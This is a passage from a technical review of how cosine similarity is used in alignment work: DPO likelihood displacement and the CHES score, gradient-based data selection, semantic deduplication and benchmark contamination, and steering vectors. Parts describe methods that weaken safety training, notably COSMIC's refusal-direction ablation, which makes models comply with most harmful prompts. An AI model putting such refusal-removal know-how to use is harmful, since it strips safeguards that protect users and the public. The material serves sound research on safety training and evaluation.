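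On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in all the models. The preferred answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring subsets and somewhat more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss.

They repeated the experiment with two other scores. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the hidden states at the end of the two answers. Neither predicted displacement. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every subset selected with these scores, so the scores did not identify the harmful pairs.

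The inner product of the last hidden states probably fails because it uses only one token from each answer. At the end of a complete answer, the model is mainly predicting that the text stops, regardless of the answer's content.

Neither the main experiment nor the additional ones tested plain cosine, but there are good reasons to expect it to do worse than CHES. The pooling formula from earlier suggests that the cosine between A and B would be close to 1 for most pairs and highest for pairs of long answers, whatever their content. Cosine also ignores the relative lengths of the two vectors, which CHES depends on.

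### How much of the score is just length?

Pairs with high CHES scores often have a longer dispreferred answer, while pairs with low scores usually have a longer preferred answer. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the inner products between hidden states from different answers, which are nearly always positive (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). When the dispreferred answer is longer, ⟨A, B⟩ has more positive terms than ‖A‖².

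The shared mean explains why nearly all the inner products are positive. Suppose every hidden state were just the shared mean μ. For answers of n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, we would have A = n⁺μ and B = n⁻μ, and so

CHES = n⁺ (n⁻ − n⁺) ‖μ‖²

One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a preferred answer of 210 tokens and a dispreferred answer of 425, for which the formula gives about 45,000 ‖μ‖². One of the lowest-scoring pairs is about a crab bisque recipe. Its preferred answer has 508 tokens and its dispreferred answer is a 16-token heading with no recipe, so the formula gives about −250,000 ‖μ‖². The formula gives the correct sign for both pairs without using their content.

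This weakens the evidence from the percentile experiment, which used CHES without a length correction. Ranking pairs by the difference in length between their answers might have reproduced much of the ordering without using hidden states, but Razin and colleagues didn't test that baseline. The theory does predict that length matters, since a longer dispreferred answer contributes more gradient terms that can lower the preferred answer's probability. But this length effect would make CHES a less useful guide to which answers are too similar.

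For filtering, they use a length-normalised score that replaces the sums with averages, a and b:

⟨a, b⟩ − ‖a‖²

If we write a = μ + ε_a and b = μ + ε_b, with both deviations at right angles to μ, the shared mean cancels and leaves ⟨ε_a, ε_b⟩ − ‖ε_a‖². This is much better, but length still affects the score because pooling more tokens shrinks ε_a. If the tokens are independent and each has total variance s², two unrelated answers have an expected score of −s²/n⁺, which is −s²/10 for a preferred answer of 10 tokens and −s²/100 for one of 100. A filter that keeps the lowest scores would therefore still favour short preferred answers.

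### When refusal training reduces refusals

The evidence that CHES is useful in practice comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuse many unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers got the same label, a reward model chose between them.

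After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had with "Never" and "No".

Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This prevented the fall, and it raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of keeping all the pairs and adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each, so the filter mostly removed the pairs one would expect to cause trouble.

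This striking result comes from a very small experiment. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% of it is only about 18 pairs. If the filtered runs followed the same recipe as the others, with one pass over the data in batches of 32, they made a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs (about 55) worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The short training could partly explain why refusals didn't fall, though not why they rose. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a random 5% of the pairs, which would have been useful. The learning rate was also 50 times that of the percentile experiment, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate that still lowered the loss.

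Developers may not need hidden states here, because the judge had already labelled every answer and they could keep only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. CHES would be more useful for preferences such as tone or helpfulness, where no such label exists, but Razin and colleagues leave its use in general instruction following to future work.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average change in log probability of preferred answers |
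|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −27.7 |
| DPO on all pairs, plus a term rewarding preferred answers | +28.6 |

The table shows that filtering didn't stop displacement, since the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability. The model nevertheless refused more often, so other refusals must have gained probability. The extra loss term made the preferred answers more likely but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The log probability of the preferred answers, which CHES is designed to predict, is therefore a poor guide to whether the model became safer. That depends on which answers gain probability instead, which Razin and colleagues say is hard to predict in general.

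### Harm that a score for each pair can miss

CHES scores each pair separately, but training on one pair also affects answers to other prompts. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that this effect is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. Because of the shared mean, this inner product can be large even when the prompts are unrelated. A pair that looks harmless on its own may therefore contribute to displacement elsewhere in the dataset.

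Displacement also occurs in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how their rewards compare. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers can leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines one of the two worst-affected examples from a search agent's training. A correct and an incorrect attempt were identical except that one ended in "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other in "North Queensland". GRPO gives each attempt a single reward, so it penalised almost the same tokens it rewarded.

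CHES would probably give this pair a slightly negative score. The correct attempt has the same hidden states as the wrong one, plus those for the extra word, which nearly always add to ‖A‖². DPO and GRPO weight the tokens differently, so this doesn't show that the score fails for DPO, but it suggests developers can't assume the score works for another training method.

### Should developers keep similar pairs or distinct ones?

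Razin and colleagues advise developers to collect pairs with clearly different answers. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They calculate the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss for every pair, using a model that has had preference training and a copy from before that training. This implicit reward gap measures how strongly preference training has taught the model to favour the better answer. They keep the pairs with the smallest gaps because they consider these the hardest and think the model can still learn the most from them.

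With 10% of the data, this rule beat five other selection methods on four datasets, and it beat training on all the data in over 67.5% of cases. The best share to keep was between 10% and 15%.

The theory behind the rule is weaker than the results. In DPO, the gradient for a pair is a weight, σ(−gap), multiplied by the gradient of the gap. Qi and colleagues point out that the weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and approaches zero for large positive gaps. But the gradient of the gap is proportional to G⁺ − G⁻, which vanishes as the two answers become identical, so a small gap does not guarantee a strong training signal. Negative gaps have even larger weights, and because the rule ranks gaps by signed value, it selects those pairs first. In these pairs the model favours the rejected answer, and some of them are probably labelling errors.

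The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A pair can have a small gap because its answers are nearly the same or because the model hasn't learned to tell two quite different answers apart, and filtering by CHES would mainly remove the first kind. The studies also measure different outcomes. Qi and colleagues test general alignment tasks, including training separate reward models, which don't generate answers and so can't suffer from likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following. The advice to avoid near-identical pairs has more direct support in safety training, where a shift from refusing to complying is much worse than a change of wording.

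Neither rule accounts for how good the answers are. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held one answer in each pair fixed and varied the quality of the other. Improving the preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, but changing the quality of the dispreferred ones made little difference. Improving the preferred answers also helped when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. They conclude that increasing the contrast between answers works mainly because it tends to improve the preferred ones.

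A similarity score can't detect this, because two excellent answers can be as close to each other as two bad ones. However, Pan and colleagues go too far in one theorem, which states that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that is absent from the data. This can't hold in a language model, because all answers share the same parameters. In OLMo-1B, for example, "Yes" gained probability even though it wasn't part of the pair.

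### Choosing other training data by gradient

Developers also select ordinary fine-tuning examples, which have one answer instead of two. They may want examples that teach a particular skill, or want to remove examples that undermine safety. The latter are hard to spot by reading them. As Razin and colleagues note, He, Xia and Henderson are among several groups who found that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can undo a model's safety training. (One way to flag such data is to project hidden states onto a persona vector, a direction linked to a character trait.)

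Gradients offer a more direct test. If we train on an example z with a small learning rate η, the loss on a target example x falls by about

η ⟨∇L(z), ∇L(x)⟩

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. A selection method called LESS, by Xia and colleagues, compresses these gradients by random projection and favours examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of a few target examples. Because part of each gradient is a prediction error multiplied by a hidden state, a shared mean in the hidden states can make gradients look alike too.

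Cosine also ignores the size of the update. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) compares selection scores in a simplified linear model of training. Suppose the ideal update is (1, 0). Cosine gives (10, 0) the same score as the ideal update, although (10, 0) would overshoot. The inner product gives (1, 5) the same score as the ideal update, although (1, 5) would also move the model far in an irrelevant direction. The paper proposes a normalised measure of loss reduction that is highest only for the ideal update.

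*TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2024) whitened the gradients before comparing them and measured how well the similarity scores predicted the effect of training data changes on a model's outputs. Whitening raised the correlation-based score from 0.017 to 0.098, a large relative improvement, but both scores are low. Scaling the whitened gradients to length 1 made almost no difference (0.098 instead of 0.097). The task was also to predict vehicle movements, not to train a language model.

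TAROT was also used to select 5% of an instruction-tuning dataset for two language models. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.0 when trained on data selected by TAROT and 62.6 when trained on data selected by LESS. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the scores were 66.9 and 66.3. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. TAROT also uses a different selection algorithm from LESS, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from whitening.

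In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) separate the corrections more clearly. They selected long worked solutions to maths problems for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The 50 strongest principal directions contained 87% to 89% of the variance in the gradients, and were much the same whichever maths test they were selecting for. Using rankings based only on these directions, they identified the intended test, out of five, 56% of the time. This rose to 71% after they removed the mean and these directions.

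They then trained the model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways and averaged its scores on four maths competitions.

| How the examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 41.4 |
| By cosine between text embeddings of the problems | 43.6 |
| By cosine between gradients | 44.9 |
| The same, after subtracting the mean gradient | 45.3 |
| The same, after also removing the strongest directions | 45.9 |
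| The same, multiplied by the size of the relevant part of the gradient | 46.5 |

The last four methods chose from a pool that the text embeddings had already narrowed down. The uncorrected cosine between gradients provided most of the gain over random selection, and both corrections together added only about one point. That improvement wasn't consistent. On the 2024 AIME competition, the uncorrected cosine scored 36.9 and the corrected one 34.6. Including the size of the gradient helped about as much as removing the strongest directions.

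In the main comparison, with 10,000 examples and eight maths tests, the full DeGMatch method averaged 60.7. LESS averaged 57.0, TAROT 57.1 and RDS+, which compares representations instead of gradients, 58.2. Choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7, though it selected twice as much text as LESS. As with CHES, a similarity score needs to beat selection by length before we can credit it with finding useful data.

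## Is a cosine threshold a safe way to remove duplicate data?

A selection method such as DeGMatch only has to rank examples, but a tool that removes duplicates also needs a cutoff. A fixed cosine threshold works well enough for thinning out repetitive web pages, where a wrong deletion does little harm, but errors matter more in alignment work.

Developers need to keep test questions out of the training data. If a model trains on reworded questions from a safety test, it may pass the test without having learned the behaviour in general, so a missed duplicate can make the model look safer than it is. Developers also need to remove duplicates from safety datasets without losing rare examples. "Which painkillers are safe with alcohol?" and "Which painkillers are dangerous with alcohol?" differ by one word, but a dataset may contain each only once, so deleting either as a duplicate would remove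 the only example of that question.

### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the standard method, which NVIDIA also offers in its data-curation software. It has four steps.

1. Run every item through a pretrained model to get one vector per item.
2. Sort the vectors into k clusters with k-means, which groups each vector with the nearest of k central points.
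3. Calculate the cosine between every two items in the same cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a threshold of 1 − ε as duplicates, and from each group of duplicates keep the item least similar to the cluster's centre.

Clustering makes the method computationally feasible. For LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned images, comparing every pair would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ cosines, and using 50,000 clusters reduces this to about 5 × 10¹². But the method can't find duplicates that fall into different clusters, and Abbas and colleagues estimate that it misses 5% to 12% of duplicates for this reason.

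The published pseudocode can also delete items that have no close match left. It drops an item if it is too similar to any earlier item in the cluster, even one it has already dropped. Suppose A, B and C lie in that order along an arc, and B has a cosine of 0.86 with each of the others. With a threshold of 0.85, the code drops B for being too similar to A, then drops C for being too similar to B. Only A remains, and its cosine with C is 0.48.

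Abbas and colleagues chose how much data they wanted to keep and adjusted the threshold by hand until they got that amount, rather than basing it on a definition of a duplicate. On LAION, a threshold of 0.97 left 72% of the images, 0.93 left 63% and 0.74 left 20%. They needed different values for C4, a collection of web text. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) set its threshold the same way.

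An image model trained on half of LAION lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. The results for text were more modest. When Abbas and colleagues removed 20% of C4 and trained a small language model once on the rest, its perplexity on a mixed set of texts rose from 47.1 to 49.0. Removing a random 20% raised it to 50.7. On held-out text from C4 itself, the two methods gave almost the same perplexity, at 42.0 and 42.2. The deleted texts were less useful than average, but these results don't measure how many of them were duplicates.

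For text, Abbas and colleagues represented each document by the final hidden state of its last token in OPT-125M, a small language model without contrastive training. Web pages that differed only in a person's name were among the first texts they removed. Deleting those pages makes sense, but many safety datasets also use templates, and the one word that changes between examples can determine whether the model should refuse.

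*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) added another stage. After removing duplicates, it clusters the remaining texts again and discards those closest to the cluster centres, which should favour unusual examples. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the result needed about 20% fewer steps to match the baseline's perplexity. D4 fixes the share of data to keep at each stage instead of a cosine threshold. This avoids choosing a cut-off, but keeping 75% in the first stage deletes a quarter of the texts even if none are duplicates. Deletions can also affect groups of people unequally. *FairDeDup* studied how deduplication affects social bias in models trained on images and text, and proposed a modified SemDeDup in response.

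### Where do the cut-offs come from?

Recent pipelines mostly use cut-offs between 0.70 and 0.90, often with little justification. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) removed training claims that had a cosine of at least 0.70 with an earlier claim, and cited two previous works for this value. But one of them, by Katherine Lee and colleagues, looks for overlapping sequences of words, so its thresholds don't apply to cosines between embeddings.

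Roy Dipta and colleagues used the same encoder with a cut-off of 0.90 to keep test claims out of the training data. A rewording with a cosine of 0.80 would therefore count as a duplicate of another training claim but not of a test claim. They say the higher value preserves the held-out distribution, but deleting training claims doesn't change the held-out set, whatever the cut-off. A lower value would have been safer, since deleting a few training claims unnecessarily matters less than leaving test claims in the training data.

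*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also used that encoder, and chose a threshold of 0.75 after trying several values and checking the clusters by hand. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) chose 0.85 for MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and acknowledges doing so without a formal sensitivity analysis. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.80 with the same encoder to reduce 44.8 million machine-written image prompts to 5.56 million.

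A cut-off that works for one encoder can fail badly on another. In Parupudi's comparison of encoders, a cut-off of 0.70 would flag roughly half of all random pairs as duplicates in E5-large but very few in paraphrase-mpnet.

The share of data that a pipeline removes also doesn't reliably show how many semantic duplicates the data contained. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, removed about 80% of 21 million web documents about manufacturing. They first used MinHash, which finds texts that share many word sequences, and then SemDeDup with MiniLM and a cosine threshold of 0.85 (a distance of 0.15). Their source had removed duplicates only within each snapshot of the web, so many of the deleted documents may have been copies of the same page from different dates. They also averaged the vectors of a long document's chunks, which tends to raise the cosine between long documents.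 Still, the model trained on the smaller corpus was slightly better at finding technical terms in text, with an average score of 82.6 instead of 82.5.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each cluster. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), which matches related concepts, takes the top 10% of cosines in each cluster as candidates. A fixed cut-off of 0.97 gave 30% fewer candidates, but the final matches were not measurably more precise. A per-cluster threshold adapts to the encoder's scale, but it flags 10% of pairs even in a cluster with no true matches. It therefore suits a pipeline that checks the candidates afterwards, as that paper's does, better than one that deletes them without checking.

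### Searching Olmo 3 for reworded test questions

The best evidence on how cosine relates to duplication comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 GB of text. Their encoder, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, ranked second at the time on a leading encoder benchmark.

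They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This includes harder tasks that contain the tested one. For example, one test question is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list, which takes the same algorithm.

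To search for duplicates, the researchers took the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to each question in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces. From these they selected either the top 100 or a random 100 in each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each question and text were duplicates, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

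Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge with their own labels on 190 pairs. The judge marked at least 96% of the identical or reworded pairs as duplicates. When the training text contained a more general task, it missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

Among 128,408 judged pairs, the duplicate rate was below 1% for cosines under about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A higher cosine therefore makes a duplicate much more likely, but 15–40% of the pairs above 0.8 were not duplicates.

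The ranking for individual questions was less reliable. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their nearest match, but 75.9% had one among their 100 nearest. For nearly half the problems, then, a non-duplicate scored higher than the closest duplicate, so any threshold low enough to catch the duplicate would also catch the non-duplicate.

The paper calls its prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge misses more real duplicates than it wrongly accepts false ones. This claim is convincing for MBPP, where every problem had a duplicate and about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. The claim is less certain for CodeForces. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, 63% of problems would have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. The first judge accepted none of the 46 unrelated or loosely related CodeForces pairs in the check, but 46 pairs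 are too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

Standard decontamination, which mostly looks for shared strings, removed few of the confirmed duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of those and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for shared strings, which partly explains the low rates. But a cosine cut-off of 0.8 on UniXcoder, an encoder for program code, did no better, removing 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

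### Do near neighbours have the same effect as duplicates?

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how these texts affect a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and measured its accuracy on the other half. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the non-duplicate training texts with the highest cosines. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles.

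| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Near neighbours, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

Near neighbours barely raised the scores on MuSR and MBPP, and they lowered the score on ZebraLogic. Being close in the embedding space therefore did not have the same effect as being the same task.

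However, a fairer test would compare duplicates and non-duplicates with the same cosine. On MuSR, where duplicates helped most, the nearest texts in the corpus had cosines of only about 0.4. MBPP comes closer to a fair test, but its scores are noisy. The gain was 7.2 points for duplicates and 2.4 for near neighbours, with a standard error of about 3.4 points on each score. The judged pairs are stronger evidence that cosine doesn't reliably indicate duplication.

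Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower rate of duplication. They estimated that 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP question, and mixed duplicates of MuSR questions into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes over the data, accuracy on questions without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training in all three models they tested. The rate was still high for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the corpus, and the duplicates of 125 questions together made up 5% of the data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a fall in the clean model's score. Even so, missed duplicates could substantially inflate a safety score by raising accuracy on questions that did not leak.

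### What happens when duplicates are rare?

The share of correct deletions depends on how common duplicates are, even if the encoder and threshold stay the same. Let r be the share of duplicates that the threshold catches, f the share of non-duplicates that it wrongly flags, and π the share of duplicates among all the pairs compared. The share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

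Suppose a threshold catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags one non-duplicate in 1,000. For a million pairs, this gives:

| Duplicates among the pairs | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A threshold tuned on repetitive web pages could therefore be wrong about nearly every text it flags in a varied dataset. Test questions are an extreme case. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 350 million texts and found a few duplicates per CodeForces problem. If a problem had five duplicates, this threshold would find four or five of them but also flag about 350,000 other texts.

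The same threshold also deletes a larger share of unique items as a dataset grows, because each item has more chances of a false match. LAION's clusters contain 8,748 images on average, so SemDeDup compares an image halfway through a cluster's order with about 4,400 earlier ones. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes the threshold, and these errors are independent, a unique image at that position has a 35% chance of deletion. In a dataset a tenth of the size with the same number of clusters, the chance is 4%. Examples far from everything else are safer than this suggests, but rare examples with common wording are at risk.

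Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing thresholds with a small model trained to recognise duplicates. Their CodeForces classifier caught 107 of 128 duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs, so 97% of its flags were correct. But a quarter of the pairs in that test were duplicates. If only one pair in 10,000 were a duplicate, about 1% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Such a classifier is useful for checking a shortlist chosen by cosine, but not for searching a whole corpus.

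### What does a good encoder still miss?

Cosine similarity suits deduplication better than any other alignment use, provided the encoder had contrastive training, which adjusts the cosines directly. Spiesberger and colleagues generated semantic duplicates of benchmark questions and found that cosine usually distinguished them from other pairs better than measures of word overlap did. But contrastive training teaches an encoder which texts are related, and related texts can still differ in important details.

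A cosine threshold can mistake texts with different names or numbers for duplicates. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, compared variants of school maths problems with the originals. When cosine similarity was computed from word counts, problems with new names and numbers tended to score higher than paraphrases of the original. With MiniLM, a sentence encoder, paraphrases scored highest, as they should. A sentence encoder can thus improve the ranking, but a fixed threshold may still be too low. *CREDENCE* (2026), which uses the encoder BGE-large to count redundant claims, warns that statements such as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" can score above 0.80, and uses a threshold of 0.92 instead.

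The closest evidence on negation comes from what Spiesberger and colleagues call logical complements, where the training text poses the opposite problem and the solution is the same except for a reversal. These made up 1.6% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates and 4.1% of a sample of MBPP duplicates. All of them came from the top 0.1% of cosines, so the encoder can place opposite tasks close together, but we can't tell from this how often it does. Counting them as duplicates is reasonable for programming, because a model that can select the even numbers can also remove them, but in safety data the opposite request may need the opposite answer.

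A threshold can also make the reverse error and miss duplicates, because two texts that describe the same task in different words may have too low a cosine. In 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of the MBPP sample, the two texts stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively, were ordinary paraphrases in the same language. These figures probably understate the problem, because the search could find only duplicates that the encoder had already ranked in the top 0.1%.

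## Does the angle between steering vectors show whether they do the same thing?

Steering vectors are differences between hidden states, so they don't contain the shared mean that raises the cosine between whole hidden states. A cosine of 0.9 between two steering vectors is therefore much more informative than a cosine of 0.9 between two hidden states. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because vectors that point in quite different directions can have similar effects on a model.

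### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of inputs that differ in the target behaviour. To steer a model toward honesty, a researcher might ask whether the sky is often blue, and append "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to the other. The researcher records the hidden state at the answer token in one layer, subtracts the second state from the first, and averages over N pairs:

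s = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Adding λs to the model's hidden states at that layer then steers it, with λ setting the strength.

Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes their shared mean but doesn't even out the variance across dimensions. If the two states vary independently around their averages, each with covariance matrix C, their difference has covariance 2C, and the average of N differences has covariance 2C/N. An outlier dimension in the hidden states therefore remains an outlier in the steering vector's error.

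Suppose one outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 50, and two unrelated behaviours each shift the states by 5 along a separate coordinate. The true steering vectors are (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which are at right angles. With 50 pairs, the error in the outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/50) = 10, so the estimated vectors might be (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), which have a cosine of 0.8. If the second error were −10 instead, the cosine would be −0.8.

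Closely matched pairs reduce this error because the two states in each pair vary together. Using more pairs also reduces it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors made from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely from one random sample to the next. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other.

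More pairs don't help if the two sides differ in something besides the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a formality vector by contrasting prompts such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request to text a friend about the quarter. The vector probably represents the difference between emails and text messages as well as formality.

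### Do the pairs agree with one another?

Cosine can be used to check a steering vector before applying it. Braun and colleagues made vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat. They made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the answer that didn't. Steering raised this relative score on average, but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

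The researchers then took the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In datasets where these cosines were high, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reaches the same conclusion with the same model and datasets. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative states overlapped less after projection onto the steering vector.

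The lengths of the vectors may explain part of the result on effect size. If every pair's difference has length L and the differences have an average cosine of c with the steering vector, the steering vector has length Lc. With L = 10, a dataset with an average cosine of 0.8 produces a vector of length 8, and one with 0.2 produces a vector of length 2. Braun and colleagues mostly added the vectors at full length (λ = 1), so vectors from datasets with more agreement probably steered the model more strongly. The result on backfiring is harder to explain this way, because when steering is weak, the length of a vector changes how far the scores move but not whether they move up or down.

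The number of pairs also affects the score, because each pair is included in the average it is compared with. For N random differences of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the average cosine with their mean is about 1/√N, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.45 for five. A developer who screens behaviours with this score should therefore use the same number of pairs for each. Screening is then a good use of cosine, because the comparison stays within one layer of one model and the developer can check the predictions on held-out questions.

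### Choosing a direction

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine similarity to choose a refusal direction without looking at the model's answers. It computes five candidate directions for each layer by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones at each of the last five positions before the answer.

Let a be the average state on harmless prompts and b the average on harmful ones, both measured as the model starts its answer. For each candidate, the method adds the vector while the model reads harmless prompts, which gives a₊. It also removes the states' component along the vector while the model reads harmful prompts, which gives b₋. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

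cos(a₊, b) + cos(b₋, a)

The method calculates this score on the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. It excludes candidates from late layers and those that greatly change the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

Across eight models, the chosen directions were generally competitive with those from an older method that looks for refusal words in the output. Siu and colleagues also tried a system prompt that made six models refuse everything during selection, so their answers could not guide the choice. When the models were then tested without that prompt, removing the chosen direction made five of them comply with 46% to 90% of 512 harmful prompts, within two percentage points of the usual result. The sixth, Gemma-2-27B, complied with 0%. A gentler form of removal, which sets the value along the direction to its average for harmless prompts,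 raised that to 53%.

Cosine similarity depends on the origin, though they justify choosing it partly by claiming that it doesn't. The rule can still work, because it compares all candidates with the same two targets, and a shared mean would mostly compress their scores without reordering them.

### Can different vectors have the same effect?

Researchers also use cosine to judge whether two vectors act through the same mechanism, but Braun and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this method. They made vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, some with the answer already filled in and others with instructions or examples that encouraged the behaviour. Cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven kinds worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Sampling error can't explain the low cosines,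 because the vectors changed little between samples of this size.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue more generally that a model's behaviour can't single out one steering vector. For a small push of strength α along v, the scores of the next token change by about αJv. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how fast each token's score changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if only the first two of three coordinates affect the output, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) do the same thing, although their cosine is 0.20. (Unlike the coordinate freedom discussed earlier, this doesn't require any change to the model's weights.)

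The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that such directions exist in the middle of a language model. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so its rank can be as high as d, and at that rank Jv₀ = 0 only when v₀ is zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt.

To estimate how many such directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected hidden states from 200 prompts and counted the directions with noticeable variance. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and treated the rest as having no effect. But 200 states can vary along at most 199 directions in any model. Pushing the states along a direction may also change the output even if these prompts don't differ along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between variance and effect on the output.

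### Testing the perturbation experiment

Their main experiment adds a random vector of length 1, at right angles to v, and checks whether steering changes. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, five traits such as politeness and truthfulness, and 100 test prompts. Classifiers scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They count anything below 0.2 as negligible.

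With 100 independent answers in each condition, noise alone would give an average size of about 0.11, so the added vector seems to have had almost no effect. But the paper doesn't give the length of v, which was an average of differences and not scaled to length 1. If v had length 10, the original and perturbed vectors would have a cosine of 0.995. Even if v had length 1, the cosine would be 0.71. The experiment therefore never compares two vectors at right angles, and may only show that steering still works after a very small change to the vector.

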